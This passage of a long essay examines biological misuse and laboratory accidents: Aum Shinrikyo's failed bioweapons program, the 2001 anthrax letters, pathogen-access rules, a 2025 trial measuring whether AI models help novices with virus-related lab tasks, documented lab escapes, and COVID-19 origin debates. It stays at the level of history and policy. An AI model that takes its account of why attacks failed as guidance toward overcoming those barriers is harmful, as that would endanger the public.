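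Asahara preached that the world would soon end and that only his followers would survive. In 1990 he and other Aum members ran for parliament and won almost no votes. After that he seems to have decided to bring about the end himself, by killing large numbers of people.

Most of what outsiders know about the biological program comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study based on interviews with former insiders, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had shown more interest in the chemical attacks because those had killed people, according to *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the 2012 study. The interviews took place more than a decade after the events, so many details depend on the memories of people who had reasons to slant their accounts.

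The cult began with botulinum toxin, a very potent poison that some bacteria produce. In 1990, members sprayed their preparation from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the police didn't notice. Aum tried the toxin again in 1993, and that summer it released anthrax bacteria from the roof of its building in the Kameido district of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, and officials took samples but did not test them for pathogens at the time. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reports a later survey of doctors in the area, which found no human cases.

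Asahara also took 16 doctors and nurses to Zaire, supposedly on a medical mission but actually to look for the Ebola virus. In March 1995, Aum planned to release botulinum toxin in a subway station, but the member responsible deliberately left the toxin out of the devices. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, an article about an earlier American case, counts ten failed attempts by Aum with anthrax or botulinum toxin. Olson cautions that doctors could have missed some illnesses or attributed them to other causes.

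### Sarin

Aum had more success with nerve agents, which it was developing at the same time. On 27 June 1994, members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, next to the home of three judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the cult. The attack killed eight people. On 20 March 1995, five members released sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour, hoping to disrupt police raids that they knew were coming.

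Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives the toll in Tokyo as 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. A fourteenth victim died in 2020. Accounts differ on the number of injured, partly because the agency counts everyone who received compensation. Olson's early figure was just under 3,800. Aum killed 27 people in all, some of them by ordinary means.

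The subway attack could have been much worse. Aum had built a plant to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year but shut it after an accident the previous summer. Danzig and colleagues judge the chemical program more capable than the subway attack suggested, according to their summary reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011).

### Why the biological program failed

The simplest explanation is that Aum never had a dangerous organism. Takahashi and colleagues found that the bacteria from Kameido were identical to a strain that Japanese vets use to vaccinate animals against anthrax and that is harmless to most people. Two senior members said the group knew this and hoped to turn the strain into a lethal one. Bleek considers this almost certainly beyond their abilities. He thinks they most likely failed to obtain or isolate the right bacteria for making botulinum toxin.

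Fear of the police may have contributed to this. According to Bleek, Aum decided not to order anthrax bacteria from a culture collection because it feared that someone could trace the order. Iraq had obtained dangerous strains from such collections a few years earlier. If Bleek is right, the risk of leaving a paper trail helped keep a rich and murderous group from getting the bacteria it needed. This is only one case, though, and Aum may have obtained botulinum bacteria from a South American collection.

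Aum also lacked tacit knowledge, which people learn from practice and colleagues, not from written instructions. It recruited many scientists and engineers but few biologists. Its lead biologist, Seiichi Endo, had trained as a virologist and had little experience with bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the launch of the study, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

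The way the cult was run made these gaps harder to fill. To keep the program secret, its leaders did the key work themselves, which limited them to the skills of a small circle. They also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. When they tested the supposed botulinum toxin on mice, nothing happened. One member fell into a tank of it, nearly drowned and showed no sign of poisoning. Aum still sprayed it around Tokyo. A competent laboratory would have stopped after the mouse tests, but nobody at Aum seems to have had both the knowledge and the standing to say that the product didn't work.

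The police obstructed the program without knowing that it existed. In the autumn of 1990, they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took this as a sign that a raid was coming, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and did not resume serious biological work until 1992. Danzig and colleagues call the pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax" but conclude that even occasional policing was highly disruptive. More policing might have prevented the subway attack. According to a newspaper column that Wittes quotes, the police had evidence that Aum was making chemical weapons, but no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. Japan has since passed such a law.

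Secrecy and bad management can't fully explain Aum's failure with biological weapons, because the same leaders, with the same money and habits, succeeded in making sarin. Danzig thinks a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas bacteria are living things that take experience to handle. The equipment for sarin was also easy to buy. But Aum had better chemists than bacteriologists, so we can't tell from its record how much of the difference was due to biology itself and how much to poor staffing. Bleek gives both about equal weight. He adds that even with a virulent strain, the cult would probably have failed to grow it or spread it effectively.

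Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Danzig and colleagues nevertheless advise treating a botched attack as a warning that the group may try again, because Aum kept going through years of accidents and failures, and some of its failures preceded successes.

### The anthrax letters

Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone mailed at least four letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Between 4 October and 20 November, 22 people developed anthrax. Eleven had the skin form of the disease and eleven had inhaled the spores, five of whom died. These figures come from the US National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI requested as a check on the science behind its case.

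The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and later shared with laboratories around the world. The FBI compared the spores in the letters with samples of the strain from those laboratories. It concluded that the mailed spores descended from those in a flask called RMR-1029 at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland, which develops defences against biological weapons. Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines there, was in charge of the flask.

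More than 100 other people had access to it, so the genetic evidence alone could not have identified Ivins. Prosecutors also relied on his unusual late-night hours in the laboratory before the mailings, his emails and his mental state. Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him. He had maintained his innocence, according to *Panel Review Questions FBI Theory in Anthrax Attacks After 9/11* (Thomas, Cloherty and Ryan, 2011). The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

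The National Research Council agreed with the FBI that the letters contained the Ames strain and that nobody had genetically engineered it. But it found the link to the flask, RMR-1029, weaker than the Justice Department had claimed, because the genetic results were consistent with the spores coming from it but did not prove it. Some of the matching mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the FBI had not examined this possibility rigorously. The council also found no scientific basis for estimating how long preparing the spores had taken or what skills it had required. It did not assess the rest of the FBI's evidence or say whether Ivins was guilty.

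The case against Ivins was therefore never tested in court, and the main scientific evidence for it is suggestive but not conclusive. The FBI had already made a serious mistake by pursuing Steven Hatfill, another former scientist at the same institute, for years. In 2008 the government settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million. The evidence for a laboratory source is stronger than the evidence against any one person, because the Ames strain was kept mainly by laboratories, which shared it with one another. Whoever sent the letters probably worked with the strain or got it from someone who did.

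### The insider problem and the rules that followed

If the FBI was right that Ivins sent the letters, the attacker already had nearly everything that Aum had failed to acquire despite its wealth. Ivins had a virulent strain, long experience of growing it and a legitimate reason to be in the laboratory at night. Locks, export licences and secrecy about methods do little to stop such a person. Treaty inspectors would not have found anything suspicious in a vaccine laboratory either.

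In 1995, a man with links to white supremacist groups obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and the US Congress responded by regulating transfers of listed dangerous pathogens, which officials call "select agents". But a laboratory that kept its stocks without transferring them didn't have to tell the government about them. After the anthrax letters, Congress barred several categories of people from possessing select agents, including anyone with a serious criminal record. A 2002 law also required laboratories to register the select agents they held, and everyone with access to pass an FBI background check. Britain introduced similar rules at about the same time.

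These rules made it much easier to find out who had which pathogen, a task that took the FBI a great deal of work in 2001, but it is less clear that they would have stopped the attack. A background check looks for things like convictions, and Ivins had none. He kept working with anthrax for several years after the checks began. In 2011, a panel of psychiatrists and other experts concluded that his history of mental illness should have kept him from getting a security clearance, but the army had never put the relevant information together. Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous listed agents have had to keep assessing whether their staff are suitable. This addresses the insider problem more directly, though it depends on supervisors and colleagues reporting their worries.

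The United States has had no comparable attack since 2001, but it had none in the decades before either, so the lack of attacks since then is weak evidence that the new rules work. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* lists the letters as the only successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen in that period.

The government also responded by raising civilian biodefence funding from well under $1 billion in 2001 to several billion a year. Much of the money went to new high-containment laboratories and their staff. In 2008, a commission appointed by Congress reported that nearly 15,000 people were approved to handle select agents. Nobody knows exactly how much that number had grown, because there was no register before 2002.

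Suppose, for illustration, that each approved person has a one in a million chance per year of misusing a pathogen. With 15,000 approved people, the chance of at least one misuse is about 1.5 percent a year. If better vetting halves the risk per person while the number of people doubles, the total risk stays the same. The new laboratories also produced vaccines and treatments that could save many lives in an attack or a natural epidemic, so the expansion may still have been worthwhile. But giving more people access to pathogens is an odd main response to an attack by an insider, and more staff also means more opportunities for accidents.

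### Is biological misuse hard?

Many people infer from Aum's failure that biological weapons are out of reach for terrorists. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the most developed case for a similar view in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with former weapons scientists. She argues that analysts worry too much about materials and published instructions, and that programs succeed through stable teams whose members learn from one another over years. Even the Soviet program struggled to reproduce its own work at a new site. A group that keeps its work secret will tend to learn more slowly, because people who may not talk to one another can't pass on what they know.

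Her argument fits Aum closely but the letters less well, because an experienced specialist already has tacit knowledge from a legitimate job and doesn't need to build a secret team. It is a good reason to expect outsiders to fail, but not the thousands of people who already have the skills. The need for tacit knowledge can also decline over time. Companies sell kits and services for tasks that once took a skilled technician, and machines now do some of them automatically.

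Another argument is that biological attacks are rare. By one estimate quoted in *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, they make up about 0.02 percent of all terrorist attacks. After the Aum attacks and the anthrax letters, several prominent Americans wrongly predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years.

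But this shows more about how often people try than about how often they would succeed. Most terrorists prefer guns and explosives, which are familiar and reliable. Aum's ten failures are much weaker evidence than ten independent attempts would be, because the same few people made the same mistakes, probably with harmless material each time. If groups have avoided biology because they think it is too hard, they might try it more often once it becomes easier.

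The difficulty of a biological attack also depends on what the attackers want. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated food in Oregon with salmonella bacteria. They infected 751 people and put 45 in hospital, but killed nobody. They wanted to make people ill for a short time, which amateurs were able to do. Killing thousands of people is far harder, and no terrorist group is known to have done it with a pathogen.

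### Does AI supply the missing skill?

An AI model has textbook knowledge and can answer questions at any hour, so it might replace some of the colleagues that a secret group lacks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with was harmless.

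The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). This was the main measure, and the difference was well within chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Participants with AI also tended to get further through each task before they failed.

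Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The trial is reasonable evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on beginners, but not against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and sat on its advisory board but had no authority over the design.

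In the participants' chat records, the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. Beginners couldn't spot these errors, which may help explain why AI didn't help more. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if much of the missing skill is easier to see than to describe.

Yet the trial also casts some doubt on the importance of tacit knowledge. More than half of the group without AI managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. Five people in that group completed all the core tasks after a few weeks of searching the internet. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials or combine the steps into a single project, so their success is far from showing that they could have made a dangerous virus on their own.

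AI shows a larger advantage in computer-based tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. In another test, the best model correctly answered 43.8 percent of difficult questions about laboratory problems, while virologists averaged 22.1 percent in their own specialties. The paper also cites an analysis arguing that people overstate the barrier of tacit knowledge, and that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. The trial showed that accurate guidance does not guarantee a successful experiment, but the models it used are now more than a year old, and better models could correct their mistakes with DNA sequences.

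AI companies became more cautious before the trial ended. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5 that August. Neither company claimed to have proof that its model could give this much help. Participants in the trial used both models, so its results give some reason to think that the companies were guarding against a danger that did not yet exist. But a company that waited for a laboratory trial of each new model would learn about a real danger only after the public had used the model for months.

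Beginners may also be the wrong people to test. Chan and colleagues suggest that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, since they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Endo, a virologist trying to grow bacteria, was such an expert. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, so their results are a poor guide to what someone like him could do with a good model.

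## Laboratory escapes that caused outbreaks

Laboratory accidents have started more outbreaks than terrorists have. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* counts 70 accidental escapes between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the wider community. The count is broad, and one of its main examples is a 1955 polio vaccine that contained live virus because the manufacturer had not fully inactivated it. Most workers who catch an infection in a laboratory do not pass it on. Apart from the Sverdlovsk anthrax release, the best-documented escapes since the BWC took effect involved smallpox, SARS, foot-and-mouth disease and Brucella.

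### Smallpox and SARS

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox in September 1978, after the disease had disappeared from nature. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. Her mother caught the disease from her and survived, and health officials prevented further spread by isolating and vaccinating contacts. A government inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a service duct, but experts disputed this in court, and nobody has proved how Parker became infected. The university was acquitted of safety offences.

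Two earlier outbreaks had been warnings. In 1966, a photographer at the same medical school was the first known patient in an outbreak of a mild form of smallpox. In 1973, an infected laboratory worker in London started an outbreak that killed two people.

WHO was already asking laboratories to destroy their smallpox stocks or hand them over, and keeping them became much harder to defend after Parker's death. About 75 laboratories held the virus in the mid-1970s. By 1984 only two did, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union.

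SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, killed almost 800 people before health authorities stopped the epidemic in July 2003. Over the next ten months, the virus infected laboratory staff in three cities. In Singapore, a student fell ill in August after working with West Nile virus samples contaminated with the SARS virus. Investigators found poor records, defective equipment and too little training. In December, a military scientist in a BSL-4 laboratory in Taipei found a leaking waste bag. In a hurry to catch a flight, he disinfected the spill badly, then travelled to a conference in Singapore. Neither man infected anyone else.

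The Beijing accident was worse. In March 2004, a student who had been working at the National Institute of Virology travelled home by train while ill with SARS. Her mother looked after her, caught it and died. A nurse also caught it from the student and infected five more people. Investigators later found that three other people at the institute had been infected independently, two of them in February, bringing the total to 11 cases.

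The student did not work with the SARS virus. Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* reports WHO's finding that staff had treated the virus to inactivate it in a BSL-3 laboratory and then used it in an ordinary one, where all the infected workers had been. WHO recommended checking whether the inactivation method worked, though it could not exclude other explanations. If the method failed, staff had carried live virus out of the BSL-3 laboratory believing it was dead, so that laboratory's containment was irrelevant. Several senior officials lost their posts, and China issued national rules on laboratory biosafety that November.

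### Two leaks at vaccine plants

In August 2007, cattle in Surrey, in southern England, fell ill with foot-and-mouth disease. The disease rarely affects people but spreads fast among livestock, and an epidemic in 2001 had cost Britain billions of pounds. The 2007 virus was a strain from 1967 that no longer circulated anywhere. A government-funded research institute and a neighbouring vaccine factory owned by the company Merial both worked with the strain at Pirbright, a few miles from the sick cattle.

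Investigators concluded that the virus had most likely escaped from a damaged drain that carried waste from the factory to the institute's treatment plant. Floodwater brought it to the surface, and construction vehicles carried contaminated mud past the farms. People on the site had known for years that the pipes needed work. The factory and the institute blamed each other, though the factory grew the virus in batches of thousands of litres and the institute used tiny amounts. The outbreak reached eight farms and other premises and infected 278 animals. Officials culled 1,578 animals, and one estimate puts the losses at £200 million.

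The agriculture ministry had licensed and inspected the site while also paying for much of the institute's work. A review after the outbreak criticised this arrangement, and the government moved inspections to its workplace safety regulator. This was probably the most useful reform to follow any of these accidents, because a ministry that pays for a laboratory has a reason not to find expensive faults in it.

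The leak in the Chinese city of Lanzhou infected far more people. In July and August 2019, a factory making animal vaccines used expired disinfectant to treat its waste gas. The gas carried live Brucella bacteria downwind to a veterinary research institute and the surrounding neighbourhoods. Brucella can cause a long illness with fever and joint pain but seldom kills. By the end of November 2020, local health authorities had tested 68,571 people and found 10,528 positive. They reported no deaths. Some people who tested positive never felt ill, and the authorities published too little clinical data for outsiders to estimate how many became ill. The factory lost its licence to make the vaccine.

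Laboratory biosafety levels would have been a poor guide to the risk at either site. A factory may handle a familiar, fairly mild organism in such large amounts that a small fault in its drains or chimneys can release a lot of it.

Investigators could trace most of these outbreaks because the pathogen was unlikely to have come from a natural source. Smallpox had vanished from nature, the foot-and-mouth strain was 40 years old and the Lanzhou bacteria matched a vaccine strain. If a laboratory released a pathogen already common in the area, doctors would probably take the cases for natural ones. *Genomic population structure associated with repeated escape of Salmonella enterica ATCC14028s*, for example, infers from genome comparisons that a widely used laboratory strain of salmonella escaped several times. Its close relatives have turned up in rivers and on vegetables, and they continue to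 infect people and animals.

### The influenza of 1977

The H1N1 influenza virus stopped circulating in people in 1957, when another strain replaced it. In May 1977, it reappeared in northeast China, then spread through the Soviet Union and around the world. It mostly caused mild illness in people under about 21, because older people had some immunity from earlier exposure. Estimates of deaths vary widely.

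The 1977 influenza virus was nearly identical to strains from 1949 and 1950. Influenza viruses change constantly as they spread, so this one must have been kept in a freezer for most of the time in between. Few scientists now doubt that people reintroduced it, but there is disagreement about how.

The 1977 H1N1 virus may have infected a laboratory worker, or researchers may have given people an experimental live vaccine that they had not weakened enough. Many samples from 1977 grew poorly at higher temperatures, a property that vaccine researchers of the time often selected for. Researchers also had a new reason to work on old H1N1 strains, because an outbreak at a US army base in 1976 had raised fears of an H1N1 pandemic. This evidence suggests that the virus came from vaccine research, but doesn't show whether it escaped from a laboratory or reached the public in a trial. Chinese and Soviet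 virologists denied an accident, and no records of a trial have emerged.

If a worker caught the virus, this was by far the largest known laboratory escape, with millions of infections. If it came from a vaccine trial, better containment would not have prevented it, and the mistake was judging the vaccine safe to give to people. The event should therefore be excluded from estimates of how often viruses escape from laboratories, although it is still strong evidence that a stored virus can cause a pandemic.

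The freezer argument can also be wrong. In 1995, an epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a disease that mosquitoes spread among horses and people, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. The virus matched a 1963 strain that a local laboratory had used, which led many scientists to suspect an escape. But the same strain caused outbreaks again between 2000 and 2003, far from any laboratory known to work with it, so it may be able to survive in nature for years with little change. The argument is more reliable for human influenza, because scientists have a long record of how fast it changes.

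### The origin of COVID-19

The evidence for a natural origin of Covid-19 centres on the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan. Many of the earliest known patients had worked at the market or lived near it. Traders there sold live wild animals, and swabs from the stalls contained genetic material from the virus and from raccoon dogs, which can carry it. The New Republic's *The Case Against the Covid-19 Lab Leak Theory* (2021) points out that the viruses behind SARS and MERS, a related disease, also evolved in nature. Sceptics reply that doctors may have looked hardest for cases linked to the market and that nobody has found an infected animal from it.

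A laboratory accident is a plausible origin of Covid. The outbreak began in Wuhan, which has one of the world's largest collections of bat coronaviruses. The Wuhan Institute of Virology did some of its coronavirus work at BSL-2 and was a partner in an unfunded 2018 proposal to modify such viruses. *A New Piece of the Puzzle of Covid's Origin* (Silver, 2026) reports that the city's biohazard disposal system had a series of failures in the months before the pandemic. However, there is no public evidence that the institute had the virus, or one close enough to have produced it, before the outbreak. Reports that three of its employees sought medical care in November 2019 are weak evidence, as The New Republic argues, because flu season was starting and people in China often go to hospital for minor complaints.

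WHO's advisory group concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence leaned towards an animal source for COVID-19. It could not rule out a laboratory origin because China had not supplied the requested data. A WHO-led team visited China in early 2021, but WHO had not been able to send another by late 2023, according to Arab News' *WHO asks China for more data on respiratory illnesses outbreak*. US intelligence agencies are divided. The CIA has favoured a laboratory origin since January 2025, but with low confidence.

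*Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) reports that the release in July 2026 of pandemic diaries by Anthony Fauci, formerly the US government's best-known infectious disease official, revived the argument over COVID-19's origins. *Forget about COVID-19's origins* (Vora, 2026) calls the partisan fight a waste of time and money that distracts from preventing the next pandemic. Vora is right that governments can improve both laboratory safety and the monitoring of animal markets without knowing how the pandemic began. But knowing would affect how much they should spend on each.

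On the published evidence, the market is the more likely source of COVID-19, but a laboratory accident remains possible. COVID-19 therefore shouldn't count as a laboratory escape. The four confirmed cases of escape, from Birmingham to Lanzhou, killed two people in total, while COVID-19 killed millions, so an estimate of the typical number of deaths from an escape would depend almost entirely on whether it included COVID-19.

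### What the counts can and can't measure

Stuart Blacksell and colleagues searched journals and news reports from 2000 to 2021 for laboratory-acquired infections and escapes. They found 16 escapes and 309 infected people, eight of whom died. About half of the infections involved one common type of salmonella, so the total is a poor guide to accidents with more dangerous pathogens. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* reports that 69.3 percent of the incidents involved procedural errors by staff. That percentage is somewhat uncertain because the cause of a laboratory infection often remains unknown, according to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*.

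*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, by David Manheim and Gregory Lewis, lists 71 events, both accidents and deliberate attacks, involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. Their search was not systematic, and their table contains mistakes, such as classing smallpox as a bacterium and, it seems, listing one outbreak among cattle twice. But an earlier review of the medical literature, which they compared with their list, had found only three of the 71 events. They consider their own list a "generously underestimated lower bound".

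Most of the events on the list happened in the United States. Many of the records became public only through American freedom-of-information requests, so the list doesn't show that American laboratories are more dangerous.

The 309 infections that Blacksell and colleagues found average about 14 a year, but nobody can turn that into a reliable rate because there are no good worldwide figures for the workforce or the share of infections that go unreported. If 100,000 people worldwide worked with pathogens in laboratories, the rate would be 14 infections per 100,000 workers a year, but with a million workers it would be 1.4. If one infection in ten becomes public, both rates should be ten times higher, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1.4 to 140. Even a reliable headcount wouldn't account for differences in exposure between someone who handles a virus for an hour a month and someone who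 does it every day.

The United States has better data on the most dangerous pathogens. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 639 reports of possible releases from 2004 to 2010. Eleven involved infections, with no deaths and no further spread. Between 10,000 and 15,000 people had approval to work with these pathogens, so the rate was very roughly 10 to 15 infections per 100,000 approved people a year. This rate includes only infections that laboratories noticed and reported, and many approved people may have done little hands-on work. There were about 58 reports for every infection, which suggests that counting only infections leaves out many near misses.

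### Have the rules worked?

Laboratory work has almost certainly become safer for the people who do it. In surveys covering 1930 to 1978, Robert Pike and Edward Sulkin counted 4,079 laboratory infections and 168 deaths. A later literature search found 1,267 infections and 22 deaths over the next 20 years. Reported infections fell from about 83 to 63 a year, and deaths from more than three to about one, even though the number of laboratories grew a great deal. Workers stopped sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, and ventilated safety cabinets became standard. Vaccines and antibiotics also improved, which would have saved lives even without biosafety rules.

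British surveys are more useful because they recorded how many people were at risk. Walker and Campbell found nine infections in more than 55,000 worker-years in 1994 and 1995, or about 16 per 100,000. A similar survey covering 1988 and 1989 had found about 83 per 100,000. Nine cases is a small number, and laboratories with a bad record may not have replied, but a fivefold fall is too large to be due to chance.

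More recent trends are unclear. Manheim and Lewis note that one long-running survey found 143 Brucella infections up to 2004, and an extension to 2015 found another 235. The counts alone can't show whether practice became worse.

The clearest success is the consolidation of smallpox stocks. British laboratories started at least two smallpox outbreaks in the 1970s, and there has been no known laboratory case anywhere since 1978. Eradication explains part of this, since most laboratories had little reason to keep working on a disease that no longer existed. But consolidation also helped, because a laboratory that has given up the virus can't release it, however careless its staff are.

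Even with smallpox, nobody checked thoroughly for leftover stocks. In July 2014, workers found forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s in a storeroom on the US National Institutes of Health campus near Washington, and some of it was still alive. Russia keeps its remaining smallpox stock at VECTOR, a Siberian laboratory where a scientist died in 2004 after pricking herself with a needle while working with Ebola. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened after an explosion at a Russian disease research lab* (2019) describes a Western visitor who found VECTOR's high-containment units safe and secure, but so short of supplies that colleagues took his used gloves out of the bin to wear again.

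The smallpox vials were one of several embarrassments for leading American institutions. In June 2014, the CDC announced that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax bacteria that a laboratory had failed to kill. A few weeks later, it disclosed that it had accidentally sent a dangerous bird flu virus to another laboratory. In 2015, the Pentagon found that, over about a decade, an army facility in Utah had sent live anthrax samples that it believed were dead to nearly 200 laboratories. Nobody is known to have fallen ill from any of these mistakes.

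Two of these incidents involved the same kind of failure that WHO suspected in Beijing ten years earlier. This is strong evidence that laboratories were not learning enough from one another's accidents. The United States did not require laboratories to validate their inactivation methods for the most dangerous pathogens until 2017.

Biosafety rules seem to have worked well against the everyday infections that used to be common. It is much less certain that they have reduced the chance of a rare accident with a pathogen that spreads easily among people. Such accidents are too infrequent to show a trend, and the amount of relevant work has grown. The smallpox case suggests that keeping such a pathogen in fewer places is more dependable than expecting every laboratory to avoid mistakes.

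### Reporting accidents

Aviation has a better system for learning from failures. International rules require governments to investigate serious accidents to prevent more of them, not to assign blame. In the United States, pilots and controllers can report mistakes confidentially to a program that NASA has run since 1976, and reporting gives them some protection from penalties. Because regulators know how many flights take off, they can calculate whether flying is getting safer.

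No international body collects reports of laboratory accidents from every country. American laboratories must report releases of the most dangerous listed pathogens, but that rule doesn't cover many other accidents. Workers also hesitate to report accidents because they fear blame, and their employers hesitate because they fear losing funding. Byers and Harding, in *Laboratory-Associated Infections*, argue that systematic reporting would help researchers assess containment practices and base new safety measures on evidence.

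The comparison with aviation has limits. Laboratory infections are easier to miss than plane crashes, because a worker with a fever may never learn where it came from. Aviation also became safer for many reasons besides reporting, such as better engines and navigation. And a country that introduced honest reporting would at first appear to have more accidents than its neighbours. Even so, confidential reporting is cheap compared with building containment laboratories, and it could have warned the CDC and the army about failed inactivation before 2014. But it is unlikely to expose a government that wants to hide an accident.

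### The death in Irkutsk

A recent death in Russia illustrates that last problem. Darya Shipilova, a 28-year-old employee of the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute in Siberia, went into hospital on 29 September 2026 and died of pneumonia on 2 October. According to Callaway's *Death in Siberia lab sparks plague fears*, early reports cited local officials who said she had been exposed to plague bacteria at work. Russian health authorities then said tests had found no plague or other pathogen connected with her job.

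WHO first learned of the case from the media, according to Fakti.bg's *Смъртен случай в Русия разкри пробойни в глобалната защита срещу пандемии*, a Bulgarian report based on Politico's coverage. Russia told WHO that no laboratory accident had occurred and that the woman's contacts had developed no symptoms. On 8 October, the regional governor gave the all-clear and attributed her death to community-acquired pneumonia, as Meduza's *Siberian governor announces ‘all-clear’ following death of Russian plague research institute employee* (2026) reports.

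Outside experts doubted that this was the full story. *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) reports that the authorities initially monitored nearly 200 contacts, and Callaway puts the number in quarantine at more than 200. Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist at Brown University, told Callaway that nobody quarantines 200 people for a single case of plague. The size of the response is suspicious, but officials may have been acting cautiously before they had test results, and young people do sometimes die of ordinary pneumonia.

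UNN's *The Russian Federation refused to disclose data to the WHO*, a Ukrainian report citing The Wall Street Journal, says that WHO asked Russia for more details five times and that inspectors had warned the institute about safety problems for years. UNN also states as fact that Shipilova became infected at the institute, which WHO has not confirmed. According to NDTV's *WHO's Latest Russia Update*, WHO considers the cause of death undetermined. WHO found no evidence that the disease was spreading but could not rule out an infection at the laboratory.

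WHO published its notice on 10 October and had listed no further notice on the case in *Disease Outbreak News* by 17 November. Independent tests on samples from Shipilova might still settle the question, but Russia would have to release the samples. Until then, her death can't be counted as a confirmed laboratory infection.

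## The Asilomar moratorium on recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Most laboratory safety rules came after somebody had fallen ill, but in the 1970s molecular biologists tried to set rules before any accident. They stopped some of their experiments, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume them, and laid the basis for guidelines that American laboratories still follow. People often cite Asilomar as a model of scientists governing a risky technology themselves.

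### The worry about moving genes

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined together from different sources, often from species that don't normally exchange genes. In 1971, Paul Berg's group at Stanford University was preparing to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One possible next step was to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories that also lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object, fearing that the bacteria might carry tumour genes into people. Berg consulted colleagues, found he couldn't rule this out, and postponed that part of the work.

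The technique soon became much easier. In June 1973, Herbert Boyer told a research meeting in New Hampshire about an enzyme that could help join DNA from almost any two organisms. The scientists there voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

### The letter and the halt

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or other viruses. The letter advised caution, but not deferral, for experiments with other animal DNA. It also called for an international meeting and for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the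 main American funder of medical research. Its 11 signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

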